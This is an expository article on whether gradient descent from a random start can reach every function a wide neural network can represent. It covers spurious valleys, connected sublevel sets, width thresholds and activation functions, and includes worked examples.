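# Can gradient descent from a random start reach every function a wide neural network can represent?

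## What it means for training to reach a function

A neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable constants, its weights. A training algorithm starts from random weights, compares the network's outputs on a set of examples with the correct outputs, and changes the weights in small steps to reduce the error. A wide network, with many neurons in a layer, can compute an enormous variety of functions if its weights are chosen suitably. Training can reach only the functions that small steps from a random start lead to, and theorists have spent much of the past decade working out how much this limits what a network can learn.

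### The network and its training

Much of the theory concerns the two-layer network, which has a single hidden layer of neurons between input and output:

f(x) = U ρ(Wx)

The input x is a list of d numbers. The matrix W has one row for each of the m neurons in the hidden layer, and m is called the width. Each neuron multiplies the entries of x by the entries of its row and adds up the products. The network then applies the activation function ρ, a fixed nonlinear function of one number, to each sum, and the matrix U combines the results into the output. A common activation function is the ReLU, max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Many versions of the network also add a constant, the bias, to each neuron's sum. Giving every input an extra coordinate equal to 1 has the same effect.

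Write θ for all the weights in U and W together. A function is representable if the network computes it for at least one θ. To measure how far a given θ is from the goal, take N training examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) and average the error over them:

L(θ) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here ℓ is the error on a single example, often the squared difference. The average of ℓ over the training examples is the training loss. The population loss is the same average over the whole distribution the examples come from. Training lowers the training loss, but Petersen and Zech explain in *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2025) that the aim is good performance on new inputs, which means a low population loss.

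Gradient descent moves θ a small step in the direction in which the loss falls most steeply. With millions of examples each such step is expensive, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the direction from a small random batch of M examples:

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − αₖ ∇ (1/M) Σ ℓ(f(xⱼ), yⱼ)

The number αₖ is the step size. The gradient estimate is correct on average but not at each step, so the loss can sometimes rise. Shrinking the steps of full gradient descent towards zero gives gradient flow, the smooth motion dθ/dt = −∇L(θ). The loss then changes at the rate −‖∇L‖² and so never rises, which is one reason theorists use gradient flow. The entries of the random start θ₀ are usually drawn independently from a distribution centred on zero, with positive and negative values equally likely.

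### The universal approximation theorem

The best-known theorem about what networks can compute dates from the late 1980s and early 1990s. Petersen and Zech prove a version for activation functions that are not polynomials. For any continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and any positive tolerance, some two-layer network with biases stays within that tolerance of the function at every input in the set. The theorem fails if the activation function is a polynomial of degree r, because the network's output is then a polynomial of degree at most r, however many neurons it has.

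The proof for a smooth activation function and a single input shows what kind of theorem this is. Take two neurons with almost equal input weights, w + h and w, and give them output weights 1/h and −1/h. Together they compute

[ρ((w + h)x + b) − ρ(wx + b)] / h

which approaches x·ρ′(wx + b) as h shrinks. Repeating the trick k times and setting w = 0 gives xᵏ multiplied by a constant, the k-th derivative of ρ at b. Because ρ is not a polynomial, some b makes that constant nonzero. Networks can therefore come as close as one likes to every power of x, hence to every polynomial, and polynomials come as close as one likes to every continuous function.

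The output weights in this construction, 1/h, grow without limit as the accuracy improves, and pairs of them must cancel almost perfectly. The theorem proves only that suitable weights exist. It doesn't address whether training from moderate random weights would ever reach them, or any others that work as well. The theorem is also about approximation, because a ReLU network of finite width computes a piecewise linear function and so can come very close to x² but can't represent it exactly. For such targets, "reaching the function" has to mean getting within a chosen tolerance of it.

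### Four claims that are easy to confuse

"The network can learn this function" may mean any of the following.

1. Some setting of the weights computes the function, or comes within the tolerance.
2. A non-increasing path, a continuous path through weight space along which the loss never rises, joins the random start to such a setting.
3. Gradient descent from the random start arrives at such a setting.
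4. Gradient descent arrives in feasible time, with a number of steps and a network size that grow at most polynomially with the size of the problem.

For gradient flow, each claim implies the ones above it. A flow that converges to a solution follows a path along which the loss never increases, and a path can end at a solution only if one exists. Ordinary gradient descent can reach a solution even when there is no such path, because a large or noisy step can jump over a ridge in the loss.

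A path to a function can exist without gradient descent following it, and this gap is the easiest to overlook. Gradient descent uses only the slope at the current point, so it stops where the slope is zero, even if the loss falls again a little further on. Venturi, Bandeira and Bruna (2018), in *Spurious Valleys in Two-layer Neural Network Optimization Landscapes*, prove theorems about such paths but caution that the absence of barriers does not guarantee that a descent method converges. Sun, Li and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks*, likewise treat landscape theorems as evidence, but not proof, that training from a random start succeeds. One of their examples has three weights x, y and z, with loss (xyz − 1)². This loss has no bad local minimum. Yet if the weights follow (−1/k, √k, 1/k) as k grows, the second weight increases without bound and the loss falls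 steadily towards 1, although the best possible loss is 0. A descent method could in principle follow a route like that and never reach the minimum.

Training can also reach a function eventually but take too long to be feasible. Sun and colleagues split the gap between the final loss and the best possible loss into the error that would remain after infinitely long training and the error from stopping early. A proof that training eventually reaches the function eliminates only the first error. Controlling the second requires a bound on the running time. For some targets, such as parity functions, the standard example, no useful bound exists even though a network of modest size can represent them.

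Whether training reaches a function depends on the network's size as well as on training time. *A Convergence Theory Towards Practical Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks* (2021) distinguishes expressivity, the existence of weights that fit the training data, from trainability, the ability to fit the data from a random start using gradients. For a 1,001-layer network trained on the ImageNet image collection, the trainability guarantees then available for deep ReLU networks required at least about 10¹⁷² parameters. The largest network reported at the time had about 10¹¹, so in this case the guarantees applied only to networks far too large to build.

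### Fitting points and matching a function

All four claims come in two versions, one for the training loss and one for the population loss. Suppose the training set is the single example x = 1, y = 1. The functions max(0, x) and |x| both fit it perfectly, and two ReLU neurons can represent either, since |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x). But at x = −1, max(0, x) is 0 and |x| is 1. A theorem that the training loss goes to zero does not establish which of these functions training reaches.

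Many of the theorems in this area concern only the N training points. That problem is much easier, because a function on N points is just a list of N outputs, and N neurons are typically enough to produce any list. Venturi and colleagues show that once the width is at least N, every starting point has a non-increasing path to a global minimum of the training loss, for any continuous activation function. This includes ρ(z) = z, for which the network computes only linear functions at any width. The path then leads to the best linear fit, which may be poor if the data lie on a curve. Venturi and colleagues warn of the "danger" in studying training losses at such widths, since the proof bypasses the geometry that matters for the population loss. The required width also grows with the number of examples, so the result gives no guarantee for a network of fixed width once the data outnumber its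 neurons.

### The shape of the loss

Four terms describe the obstacles a path or a descent can meet. They are easier to understand if you picture weight space as a map and the loss as the height of the ground.

| Term | Definition | Picture |
|---|---|---|
| Sublevel set | All weight settings whose loss is at most a given value c | The ground under water after a flood up to height c |
| Spurious valley | A connected piece of a sublevel set that contains no global minimum | A lake cut off from the deepest ground on the map |
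| Spurious local minimum | A point that no nearby point improves on, although better points exist elsewhere | The bottom of a pit, or a spot in the middle of a level terrace |
| Saddle point | A point with zero gradient that is neither a local minimum nor a local maximum | A mountain pass |

Venturi and colleagues note that a loss has no spurious valleys exactly when every starting point has a non-increasing path to a global minimum. It is easy to check that such paths rule out spurious valleys. A path that never rises stays in the connected region of points whose loss is no higher than at its start, so if it ends at a global minimum, that region contains one.

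The absence of spurious valleys rules out pits, except at the global minimum, because the bottom of a pit is cut off from everywhere else the loss is as low or lower. It does not rule out terraces. A textbook exercise by Petersen and Zech misses this distinction when it asks readers to prove that, for a differentiable loss, any local minimum lies inside a spurious valley. That is true of the bottom of a pit, unless it is the global minimum, but false of a terrace with a way down at its edge.

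Saddle points are usually less of a problem than bad local minima, because the loss decreases in some direction and a random step may find it. Very flat saddle points are the exception. Sun and colleagues cite a proof that escaping saddle points of fourth or higher order is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient general method for doing it. Ruling out bad local minima is therefore not enough to prove that gradient descent converges.

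### One input, one target

A tiny network is enough to separate the path claim from the arrival claim. Take the single training example x = 1, y = 1 and m ReLU neurons with one input weight each, w₁ to wₘ. Fix all the output weights at 1. Then

f = max(0, w₁) + … + max(0, wₘ),  L = (f − 1)²

A solution exists: set w₁ = 1 and every other weight to zero. With only one example, SGD and gradient descent coincide.

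From every starting point, there is a path to a solution along which the loss never increases. If f starts below 1, we can raise w₁ alone. The output doesn't change while w₁ is negative, and once w₁ passes zero, f rises continuously to 1 as the loss falls. If f starts above 1, we can shrink all the positive weights by a common factor until f equals 1. So this loss has no spurious valleys at any width, even with a single neuron.

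Now suppose that every wᵢ is negative at the start. Every neuron outputs zero, so f = 0 and L = 1. A small change to the weights leaves them all negative and the loss unchanged, so the gradient is exactly zero and gradient descent never moves. The start is a spurious local minimum of the terrace kind. Raising w₁ would lead across the terrace to its edge, but the gradient does not point that way. Replacing the ReLU by its square makes the loss differentiable everywhere but leaves the terrace in place, which settles the textbook exercise. Training the output weights too would not help, because their gradients are also zero when every neuron outputs zero. Sun and colleagues report the same trap for a single ReLU neuron with both weights trainable.

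If the starting weights are drawn independently and symmetrically about zero, each is negative with probability 1/2, and all m are negative with probability 2⁻ᵐ. This probability is 1/2 for one neuron, 1/1024 for ten, and less than one in a million for twenty. The probability of failure depends on the starting distribution as much as on the loss, since training never fails when all the starting weights are positive.

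In every other case gradient flow succeeds. Let k be the number of positive weights, at least one. The negative weights have zero gradient and stay where they are. Each positive weight moves at the same speed, dwᵢ/dt = 2(1 − f), so f itself obeys df/dt = 2k(1 − f), and

f(t) = 1 + (f(0) − 1)·e^(−2kt)

for as long as k stays the same. If f starts below 1, the positive weights all rise, none drops out, and f tends to 1. Starting from weights 0.3 and 0.1 with the rest negative, both rise by 0.3 and end at 0.6 and 0.4.

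If f starts above 1, the positive weights decrease at the same rate, and a small one may reach zero and stay there. If the weights start at 2 and 0.1, the smaller reaches zero when the larger is at 1.9, and the larger then decreases to 1 alone. The weights cannot all reach zero, because f stays above 1 and a sum above 1 needs at least one positive term. So k never falls below 1, and the distance of f from 1 shrinks at least as fast as e^(−2t). In this case, training reaches the target in a feasible time.

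Gradient descent with finite steps behaves the same way if the step size is at most 1/(2m). With larger steps it can fail from a good start. For example, one neuron at w = 3 with step size 1 moves to 3 − 2·(3 − 1) = −1, where the output is zero and training stops.

In larger networks, a similar trap arises when neurons output zero on all the data. *Probabilistic bounds on neuron death in deep rectifier networks* (2020) and *Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning* (2024) study how likely such neurons are at a random start.

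A good start takes more neurons as the number of training examples grows, but only slightly more. With n examples and output weights of either sign, a natural requirement is that each example starts with at least one neuron that is active on it and whose output weight has the same sign as the target. A single neuron meets this requirement for a given example with probability 1/4, so m neurons all fail to meet it with probability (3/4)ᵐ. A lemma in *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data* (2025) shows that 4 log(n/ε) neurons are enough to meet the requirement for every example with probability at least 1 − ε. In that paper's setting, a width of order log n is also necessary. For 1,000 examples and a 1% chance of failure, 47 neurons are enough.

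## How a wide layer opens a downhill path from every starting point

Venturi and colleagues explicitly construct a path along which the loss never increases, proving that a width of N guarantees one exists. The construction also shows why gradient descent may end up somewhere else.

### Building the path

A network with a single output and m hidden neurons is trained on N examples. Each neuron produces one value per example, and these values form one column of a table F with N rows and m columns. If u is the list of output weights, the network's outputs on the training examples are Fu, a weighted sum of the columns. The hidden weights affect the training loss only through F.

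Adjusting u alone lets the network produce any weighted sum of its columns, and the set of these sums is called the columns' span. If N of the columns are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, the span contains every list of N outputs. The recipe first makes N columns linearly independent without changing the loss, then lowers the loss by adjusting u.

Suppose that only r columns are independent, with r less than N. We choose r independent columns and write every other column j as a weighted sum of them, Fⱼ = Σ aₖFₖ. We can then reduce uⱼ steadily to zero while adding aₖuⱼ to each uₖ at the same pace, which keeps the outputs exactly the same throughout. Doing this for every such neuron j leaves m − r neurons with an output weight of zero, so we can change their hidden weights without changing the outputs. We change the hidden weights of one of these idle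 neurons until its column leaves the span of the chosen columns, which adds one independent column, and repeat. Getting from r to N independent columns takes N − r idle neurons, and there are m − r of them, so m ≥ N is enough. This is the only step in the proof that uses the width.

There is always such a position for an idle neuron unless the columns already span everything the activation function can produce on these examples. For ρ(z) = z and inputs of d numbers, that happens after at most d columns. Once the columns span all of this, no wider network of the same kind could fit the examples any better, so the recipe can go on to the next stage.

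Now hold the hidden weights fixed. The outputs depend linearly on u, and the usual error functions are convex in the output, which means that a straight line between two points on the graph never passes below the graph. The loss is therefore convex in u as well. If u* is the best choice of output weights, then for t between 0 and 1

L((1 − t)u + tu*) ≤ (1 − t)L(u) + tL(u*)

and a convex function cannot rise on the way to its minimum. The straight line from u to u* is a non-increasing path, and it ends at a global minimum because the columns span every list of outputs available to the network. Cross-entropy, the standard error function for classification, often has no best u, since the loss keeps falling towards zero as the weights grow. The path then gets as close to the lowest value as one likes.

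### A start from which gradient flow gets stuck

Two ReLU neurons and two examples illustrate both the path and its limits. Suppose the target is 1 at both x = 1 and x = −1, the hidden weights start at 1 and 2, and both output weights start at 1. Both neurons are active at x = 1 and inactive at x = −1, so their output columns are (1, 0) and (2, 0), and neuron 2 is redundant.

| Point on the path | Hidden weights | Output weights | Outputs at x = 1 and x = −1 | Loss |
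|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 2 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 2.5 |
| Neuron 2 idle | 1, 2 | 3, 0 | 3, 0 | 2.5 |
| Neuron 2 moved | 1, −1 | 3, 0 | 3, 0 | 2.5 |
| Output weights solved | 1, −1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0 |

On the last leg the loss is 2.5(1 − t)², which falls smoothly to zero.

Gradient flow from the same start gets stuck at a loss of 0.5. The example at x = −1 activates neither neuron, so it contributes nothing to the gradient, while the example at x = 1 lowers the output there from 3 to 1. Neither hidden weight changes sign along the way, because w₁ stays equal to u₁ and shrinks without reaching zero, and w₂² − u₂² keeps its starting value of 3, so w₂ can never fall below √3. The output at x = −1 therefore stays at 0. The end point is a spurious local minimum, because every small change of the weights leaves both neurons inactive at x = −1. This does not contradict the theorem, since the recipe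 works from there too, by making neuron 2 idle and moving it to the other side.

Gradient flow cannot follow the recipe here, whatever the numbers, because it moves the weights only while the loss is strictly falling. The loss stays constant along the first half of the recipe's path, so gradient flow either stays still there or leaves the path.

A random start may not need the level stretch. In this example, two hidden weights with random signs give independent columns half the time, and with m neurons the chance that all the signs agree is 2^(1−m). If the columns start out independent, and we freeze the hidden weights and train only u, the problem is convex and gradient descent with small enough steps solves it. Ordinary training changes F and u together, and that joint problem is not convex. Venturi and colleagues say their results do not explain how the first layer moves.

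The recipe also does not determine which of the many networks that fit the N examples it reaches, because an idle neuron can move to any position that makes the columns independent.

### Deep networks with one wide layer

In a deeper network the last stage fails, because the layers above the wide one form a network of their own and the loss is not convex in their weights. *On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (Nguyen, 2019) avoids this problem by inverting the upper layers.

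Nguyen's theorem applies to fully connected networks with a convex loss and distinct training inputs. One hidden layer must have at least N neurons, and the layers after it must get strictly narrower through the output layer, though the first of them can be as wide as the wide layer or wider. The activation function must be strictly increasing or strictly decreasing and must take every real value. The leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small positive slope instead of replacing them with zero, meets this condition, but the ReLU does not. The activation function also can't be a weighted sum of shifted copies of itself, which rules out straight lines but allows every continuous piecewise linear function with at least two pieces.

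Under these conditions the loss has no bad valleys. Nguyen defines a valley slightly differently from before, as a connected piece of the region where the loss is strictly below some level c. A valley is bad if the loss inside it cannot come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible value. Because the inequality is strict, the proof can first shift the weights slightly while keeping the loss below c, so that no two examples give the wide layer the same input. It then gives the wide layer N independent columns, much as in the two-layer recipe.

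Beyond the first layer above the wide one, each weight matrix leads to a narrower layer, so it has a one-sided inverse after an adjustment that doesn't raise the loss. The activation function is also invertible. We can therefore work backward from any list of final outputs to find weights just above the wide layer that produce it. We then move the outputs in a straight line from their current values to better ones, solving for these weights at each point. Because the loss is convex in the outputs, it never rises above its starting value along this path.

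This does not work for ReLU networks, because max(0, z) has no inverse. For them, Nguyen proves the same conclusion only when every hidden layer has at least N neurons, a much stronger requirement than one wide layer. Li, Ding and Sun note that the ImageNet competition has about 1.2 million training images, while the widest layers of VGG and Inception have about 3 million and 1.3 million neurons. One layer of width N may therefore be feasible in practice, although both networks are convolutional and the theorems cover fully connected ones.

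### One valley or several

A loss without bad valleys can still have several separate valleys that contain global minima. Nguyen proves that a first layer of at least 2N neurons makes every sublevel set connected, under the same conditions on the activation function and with strictly decreasing widths from the second layer on. A path whose loss never exceeds c then joins any two weight settings with loss at most c, so all the global minima lie in a single valley. The width 2N leaves room to keep N independent columns in use while assembling N others.

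*A Note on Connectivity of Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (Nguyen, 2021) reduces the required width to N + 1 neurons. Among N + 1 columns in N-dimensional space, at least one is always a linear combination of the others, so one neuron can always be made idle. The idle neuron can then become a copy of any neuron k and take over its outgoing weights, which leaves k idle and free to move to a new position. Repeating these steps can put the neurons in any arrangement.

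With only N neurons, none is spare, and the sublevel sets can be disconnected. For example, a network with two neurons and two outputs might have to fit two examples with targets (1, 0) and (0, 1). A perfect fit requires FU = I, where U is the two-by-two matrix of output weights, so F must have a nonzero determinant. Swapping the two neurons gives another perfect fit, but it exchanges the columns of F and flips the sign of the determinant. Any path between the two solutions must therefore pass through determinant zero, where no perfect fit is possible. Nguyen's general version uses the same proof and requires as many linearly independent target vectors as neurons, so it does not apply to a single-output network with two or more neurons.

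None of this hurts training from a random start. Two-layer networks of width N still have no spurious valleys, and gradient descent needs to reach only one good valley. Connectedness matters more for paths between trained networks, where the N + 1 condition is a serious restriction. *When Are Solutions Connected in Deep Networks?* (2021) considers widths that grow more slowly than N, where the network can no longer realise arbitrary outputs at each layer. It also points out that analyses of whole sublevel sets often ignore which solutions SGD tends to find.

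### Any continuous activation function, and one neuron too few

A weaker result holds for any continuous activation function. Li, Ding and Sun (2020), in *On the Benefit of Width for Neural Networks*, consider networks of any depth whose last hidden layer has at least N neurons. They assume that the loss is convex and that at least one input coordinate takes a different value on every example, and they prove that the loss then has no bad basin. A bad basin is a closed and bounded set of weight settings that contains no global minimum and is surrounded by strictly higher loss. The loss can still have terraces, and it can have valleys that run off to infinity, because these are not bounded.

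The proof starts with analytic activation functions whose value and first N derivatives at zero are all nonzero. For these, the last hidden layer has N independent columns at every weight setting outside a set of zero volume. A random start with a continuous distribution therefore lands, with probability 1, at a point where adjusting the output weights alone leads strictly downhill to the lowest loss. Li and colleagues list the sigmoid and the softplus as members of this class, but the sigmoid's second derivative at zero and the softplus's third are both 0, so neither belongs once there are more than a few examples. The main theorem still holds, because its proof approximates an arbitrary continuous activation function by functions from the class and shows that the limit also has no bad basins. The limit may not have a strictly downhill path, though, as the terraces of ReLU networks show.

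If the wide layer comes earlier, the result still holds provided no later layer is wider than the one before it and the later activation functions are monotonic. This version covers the ReLU.

| Result | Width condition | Activation function | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venturi and colleagues | Two layers, hidden layer ≥ N | Any continuous | No spurious valley |
| Nguyen, 2019 | One layer ≥ N, widths strictly decreasing among the layers after it | Leaky ReLU and similar | No bad valley |
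| Nguyen, 2019 | Every hidden layer ≥ N | ReLU as well | No bad valley |
| Nguyen, 2021 | First layer ≥ N + 1, widths strictly decreasing from the second layer on | Leaky ReLU and similar | Every sublevel set connected |
| Li and colleagues | Last hidden layer ≥ N | Any continuous | No bad basin |

Li and colleagues also show that the requirement of N neurons cannot in general be lowered, even by one. For any N distinct inputs of one number each, they construct targets and an activation function for which a two-layer network with N − 1 neurons has a bad strict local minimum. The N − 1 columns span a flat sheet in the N-dimensional space of outputs. Li and colleagues choose the slope and curvature of the activation function so that every small change of the hidden weights moves the columns towards the same side of the sheet. They place the targets on the other side, so every small change takes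 the outputs further from the targets.

Their numerical example has a single neuron vρ(wx) with the Swish activation function, z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and three examples at x = 0.1, 2 and 3 with targets of about −99.9, −1.2 and 6.5. The point w = v = 1 is a strict local minimum with a total squared error of about 10,020, while the error at w ≈ −12.8 and v ≈ 359 is about 44. The targets were chosen to produce this poor local minimum, and a narrow network trained on ordinary data need not have one. How poor a local minimum the worst-case data can produce depends on the activation function.

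### ReLU networks and small climbs

The population loss covers effectively infinitely many examples, more than any layer has neurons, so exact connectedness fails even in simple cases. *Topology and Geometry of Half-Rectified Network Optimization* (Freeman and Bruna, 2016) gives an example with two clusters of inputs and two ReLU neurons, one for each cluster. Swapping the neurons leaves the error unchanged and close to zero. Every path between the two arrangements passes through a point where the two neurons' input weights are proportional, and the loss there is at least 1/2.

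Freeman and Bruna therefore allow the loss to rise a little along the path. They study two-layer ReLU networks with squared error, require each neuron's input weights to have length at most 1, and add to the loss a penalty κ‖u‖₁, a constant κ times the sum of the absolute values of the output weights. Any two networks with loss at most λ are then joined by a path whose loss never exceeds the larger of λ and a threshold ε, which depends on how well smaller networks perform. As the width m grows, the rise shrinks at least as fast as m^(−1/d). At large enough widths, a path therefore connects a random start that obeys the restrictions to a near-optimal network, with only a slight rise in loss along the way.

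This is because, among very many neurons, some must have nearly the same input weights. One neuron can replace such a group with little change in the function, leaving the others idle, and the two-layer recipe can then use them.

Baturin (2026) derives explicit rates from this mechanism for a different class of error functions in *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks*. The error must be convex and globally Lipschitz, meaning that its slope never exceeds a fixed bound. This includes two-class cross-entropy but excludes squared error. Baturin also assumes that the network has no biases, the input distribution has a finite second moment, each neuron's input weights stay within the unit ball, and the penalty κ‖u‖₁ applies with κ > 0.

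The limit on the input weights is essential. Doubling a ReLU neuron's input weights and halving its output weight leaves the function unchanged, so without the limit, repeating this rescaling could make the penalty arbitrarily small. The penalty bounds the output weights, which in turn limits how much merging neurons can raise the loss. Baturin's constants grow as κ shrinks, and the bound gives no guarantee for an unpenalised loss.

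The proof stretches every active neuron's input weights to length 1 and reduces its output weight to match, which leaves the function unchanged and does not increase the penalty. The active neurons' input weights now lie on the unit sphere in d dimensions, whose surface has dimension d − 1. To free l neurons, the proof divides the sphere into about m/(l + 1) patches with diameter of order ((l + 1)/m)^(1/(d−1)). Some patch must hold at least l + 1 neurons. The proof gives one of them the sum of the group's output weights and makes the rest idle, which raises the loss by at most a constant times the patch's diameter.

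The l free neurons first move to the positions of the neurons in the best possible l-neuron network, and the output weights then move in a straight line to that network's output weights. Because the loss is convex in the output weights, it never exceeds the larger of its two end values along this line. The same construction from the other endpoint leads to the same small network, which completes the path.

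How large should l be? A small network may have a higher loss than the two end points, and a large one requires more merging. Baturin shows that the best l-neuron network comes within a constant times 1/√l of the best loss at unlimited width. The argument draws l neurons at random from a much wider network, each with probability proportional to the size of its output weight, and bounds the sampling error. Choosing l of order m^(2/(d+1)) makes the two costs equal:

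l^(−1/2) = m^(−1/(d+1)) and (l/m)^(1/(d−1)) = m^(−1/(d+1))

So for two networks close to the best loss, the bound on the climb shrinks as m^(−1/(d+1)). For inputs of 10 numbers (d = 10), halving the bound takes 2¹¹ = 2,048 times as many neurons. If the two networks only need to stay below a fixed level above the best loss, l need not grow with m, and only the merging term remains in the bound. The bound then shrinks as m^(−1/(d−1)), and halving it takes 2⁹ = 512 times as many neurons. This faster rate is the relevant one for a random start, which is usually far above the best loss. With a single input number, there is no climb once the layer has at least 4 neurons.

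In high dimensions these rates are too slow to be useful. Images in the MNIST collection of handwritten digits have 784 pixels, so halving the near-optimal bound would take about 10²³⁶ times as many neurons. The bound assumes that the neurons' directions spread over the whole sphere, and Baturin notes that it may be far too pessimistic when the directions occupy a smaller set.

Experiments suggest that real barriers are much lower. Freeman and Bruna trained pairs of networks from separate random starts to the same loss and searched for a path between them. Their procedure draws a straight line between the two sets of weights, trains a point from its middle until the loss there falls below a threshold, and repeats this on each half until the whole chain stays below that threshold. Except in a counterexample built to fail, it connected every pair they tried, including convolutional networks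 for digits and photographs and a recurrent network that predicts the next word. The paths grew longer and needed more intermediate points as the loss fell.

Baturin tested the theorem's own setting, with inputs of 1, 2 and 4 numbers and widths from 8 to 128. With an error function that is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, the better of two constructed paths climbed at most 0.000017 above the chosen level for all 720 pairs of networks of width 16 or more. The straight line between the same networks had a median climb of 0.048. Cross-entropy gave worse results. When Baturin set a separate level for each width, based on the losses of the networks trained at that width, one pair had a climb of about 80% of the level, though there may be a lower path that neither search found. Both searches also used the weights of both end points, whereas a training run starts at one end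 and has only the local slope to go by.

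## How the activation function decides which traps can exist

The construction of a downhill path needs one neuron for every independent column of outputs. A training set of N examples allows at most N such columns. The population loss usually has no such limit, but some activation functions impose one. Venturi and colleagues count the independent functions that neurons with a given activation function can produce, and show that this count largely determines whether the population loss of a two-layer network can have spurious valleys.

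### Counting what neurons can produce

Over infinitely many inputs, a neuron's column of outputs becomes the function ρ(w·x) of x, where w is its row of input weights and w·x is the weighted sum of the inputs. Two-layer networks of any width add up multiples of such functions, and the results form a collection of functions. The upper intrinsic dimension is the number of independent functions in this collection. The lower intrinsic dimension is the smallest width at which a network can represent every function in it. The lower dimension never exceeds the upper one, and it can be much smaller because a network can adjust its input weights as well as its output weights.

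If ρ(z) = z, every function in the collection is linear. With d inputs the upper dimension is d, but one neuron can compute any linear function with a single output, so the lower dimension is 1. If ρ(z) = z², each neuron computes (w·x)², which is a weighted sum of the products xᵢxⱼ. The upper dimension is the number of different products, d(d + 1)/2. The network computes xᵀAx, where A = Σ uₖwₖwₖᵀ is a symmetric matrix. Any symmetric d-by-d matrix is a sum of d such terms, one for each eigenvector, so the lower dimension is d.

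By the same reasoning, every polynomial activation function has a finite upper dimension. Venturi and colleagues show that the upper dimension is infinite for any other activation function, unless the input distribution has only finitely many points. ReLU neurons without biases are another exception when the input is a single number. They produce only multiples of max(0, x) and max(0, −x), so their upper dimension is 2.

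### Two theorems about width

If the width is at least the upper dimension, the population loss has no spurious valleys. This holds for every convex error function and every distribution of inputs and targets that gives the neurons' outputs finite variance. The proof follows the two-layer argument, with functions in place of columns. When the distribution has only N input points, the upper dimension is at most N, so the N-neuron theorem follows.

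The opposite theorem concerns narrow networks with squared error and an activation function that is never negative. If the width is at most half the lower dimension for d − 1 inputs, some data distribution gives the loss spurious valleys. For any number M, the lowest loss inside the valley can exceed the best loss by M, and a path out of the valley may have to climb by M. The ReLU, the sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and the softplus log(1 + eᶻ) have infinite lower dimension, so the theorem applies to them at every width. Venturi and colleagues state this for two or more inputs, but for ReLU neurons without biases their proof needs at least three. The proof sets one input aside, and these neurons give only two linearly independent functions of a single remaining input.

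For 10 inputs the theorems give the following widths. The rows for z and z² assume squared error and a single output.

| Activation function | Upper dimension | Lower dimension | No spurious valleys for any distribution | Bad valleys for some distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z | 10 | 1 | Every width | Never |
| z² | 55 | 10 | 21 neurons or more | 9 neurons or fewer |
| a₁z + a₂z² + a₃z³ | 285 | At most 285 | 285 neurons or more | Theorem does not apply |
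| ReLU, softplus, sigmoid | Infinite | Infinite | No width guaranteed | Every width |

The 285 for a general cubic is the sum of 10 linear terms, 55 products of two inputs and 220 products of three. A nonzero constant term adds one more. The count grows quickly with the number of inputs, reaching about 81 million for 784-pixel MNIST images.

For the quadratic, 21 neurons are enough, fewer than its upper dimension of 55, because the loss depends on the weights only through A and is convex in A. Moving A in a straight line to its best value therefore never raises the loss, and the proof only has to find weights that produce this motion. It first rescales the neurons so that every output weight is 1, −1 or 0. If none of the 21 neurons is idle, at least 11 have output weights of the same sign. Their 11 rows of input weights lie in a 10-dimensional space, so a rotation that mixes the rows without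 changing A can make one row zero and its neuron idle. Repeating this packs all of A into 10 neurons. Ten of the idle neurons can then move to the eigenvectors of the best A, and the output weights shift gradually from the old ten neurons to the new ten.

Neither theorem shows whether traps can exist at widths from 10 to 20. Venturi and colleagues expect that a more careful proof would lower the safe width to d.

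### A bad distribution for every width

A single ReLU neuron is enough to show how the valleys arise. Suppose it has two inputs, no bias and output weight u, and there are two training examples: x = (1, 0) with target 1, and x = (0, 1) with target −3. Each output is either zero or has the same sign as u. When u is positive, the best outputs are 1 and 0, with a loss of 9/2 = 4.5. When u is negative, the best outputs are 0 and −3, with a loss of 0.5. Any path from positive to negative u crosses u = 0, where both outputs are zero and the loss is 5, so the best points with u positive lie in a spurious valley. Multiplying both targets by 10 multiplies all these losses by 100, so with large enough targets the lowest loss in the valley can exceed the global minimum by any amount.

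Venturi and colleagues extend this to m neurons by making the positive part of the target harder to match. Half of the inputs have a last coordinate of zero, and their target is a sum of m neurons with different input weights and positive output weights. The other half are nonzero only in the last coordinate, and their target is a large negative multiple of one neuron. A network whose output weights are all positive can match the first half perfectly but cannot fit the negative targets. A network with one negative output weight can match the negative targets and all but one of the m positive terms, which gives a much lower loss.

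At least one output weight has to pass through zero on the way from one arrangement to the other. At that moment at most m − 1 neurons, all with positive output weights, contribute to the function. Each ReLU neuron folds the function along the set where w·x = 0, so these neurons cannot match a sum of m neurons with m different folds, and the loss must rise before it can fall.

This is consistent with the N-neuron theorem, which takes the data as given and then finds a width at which they produce no spurious valleys. Here the width is fixed first, and the distribution is chosen to produce spurious valleys at that width. The one-neuron example has only two data points, so adding a second neuron removes the valley. Any distribution with spurious valleys at width m must therefore have more than m input points.

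The proof requires an activation function that is never negative, so that neurons with positive output weights cannot cancel one another. The leaky ReLU and tanh take negative values, so the theorem does not cover them.

### What a polynomial activation function gives up

Only polynomials have a finite upper dimension for every distribution, so they are the only activation functions for which the safety theorem gives one width that works for all data. Among the activation functions covered by both the safety theorem and the universal approximation theorem, polynomials are the only ones that are safe for every distribution and also the only ones that cannot approximate every function. For example, with ρ(z) = z², 10 inputs and 21 neurons, there is always a path to the best quadratic function of the form xᵀAx along which the loss never increases, but that function may fit a cubic target poorly.

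In *Algebraic Representability as the Limiting Regime of Grokking*, Kam, Cadet and colleagues (2026) trained networks with the activation function zᵏ and complex weights on arithmetic modulo 97. For example, given a and b, the network has to compute a + 2b and keep the remainder after division by 97. Each number enters the network as one of 97 points on the unit circle. However wide the network is, its possible outputs form a space of only k + 1 dimensions. For small whole numbers p and q, it can represent the task pa + qb only when p + q = k. It can't represent tasks such as ab or a² + b² at all.

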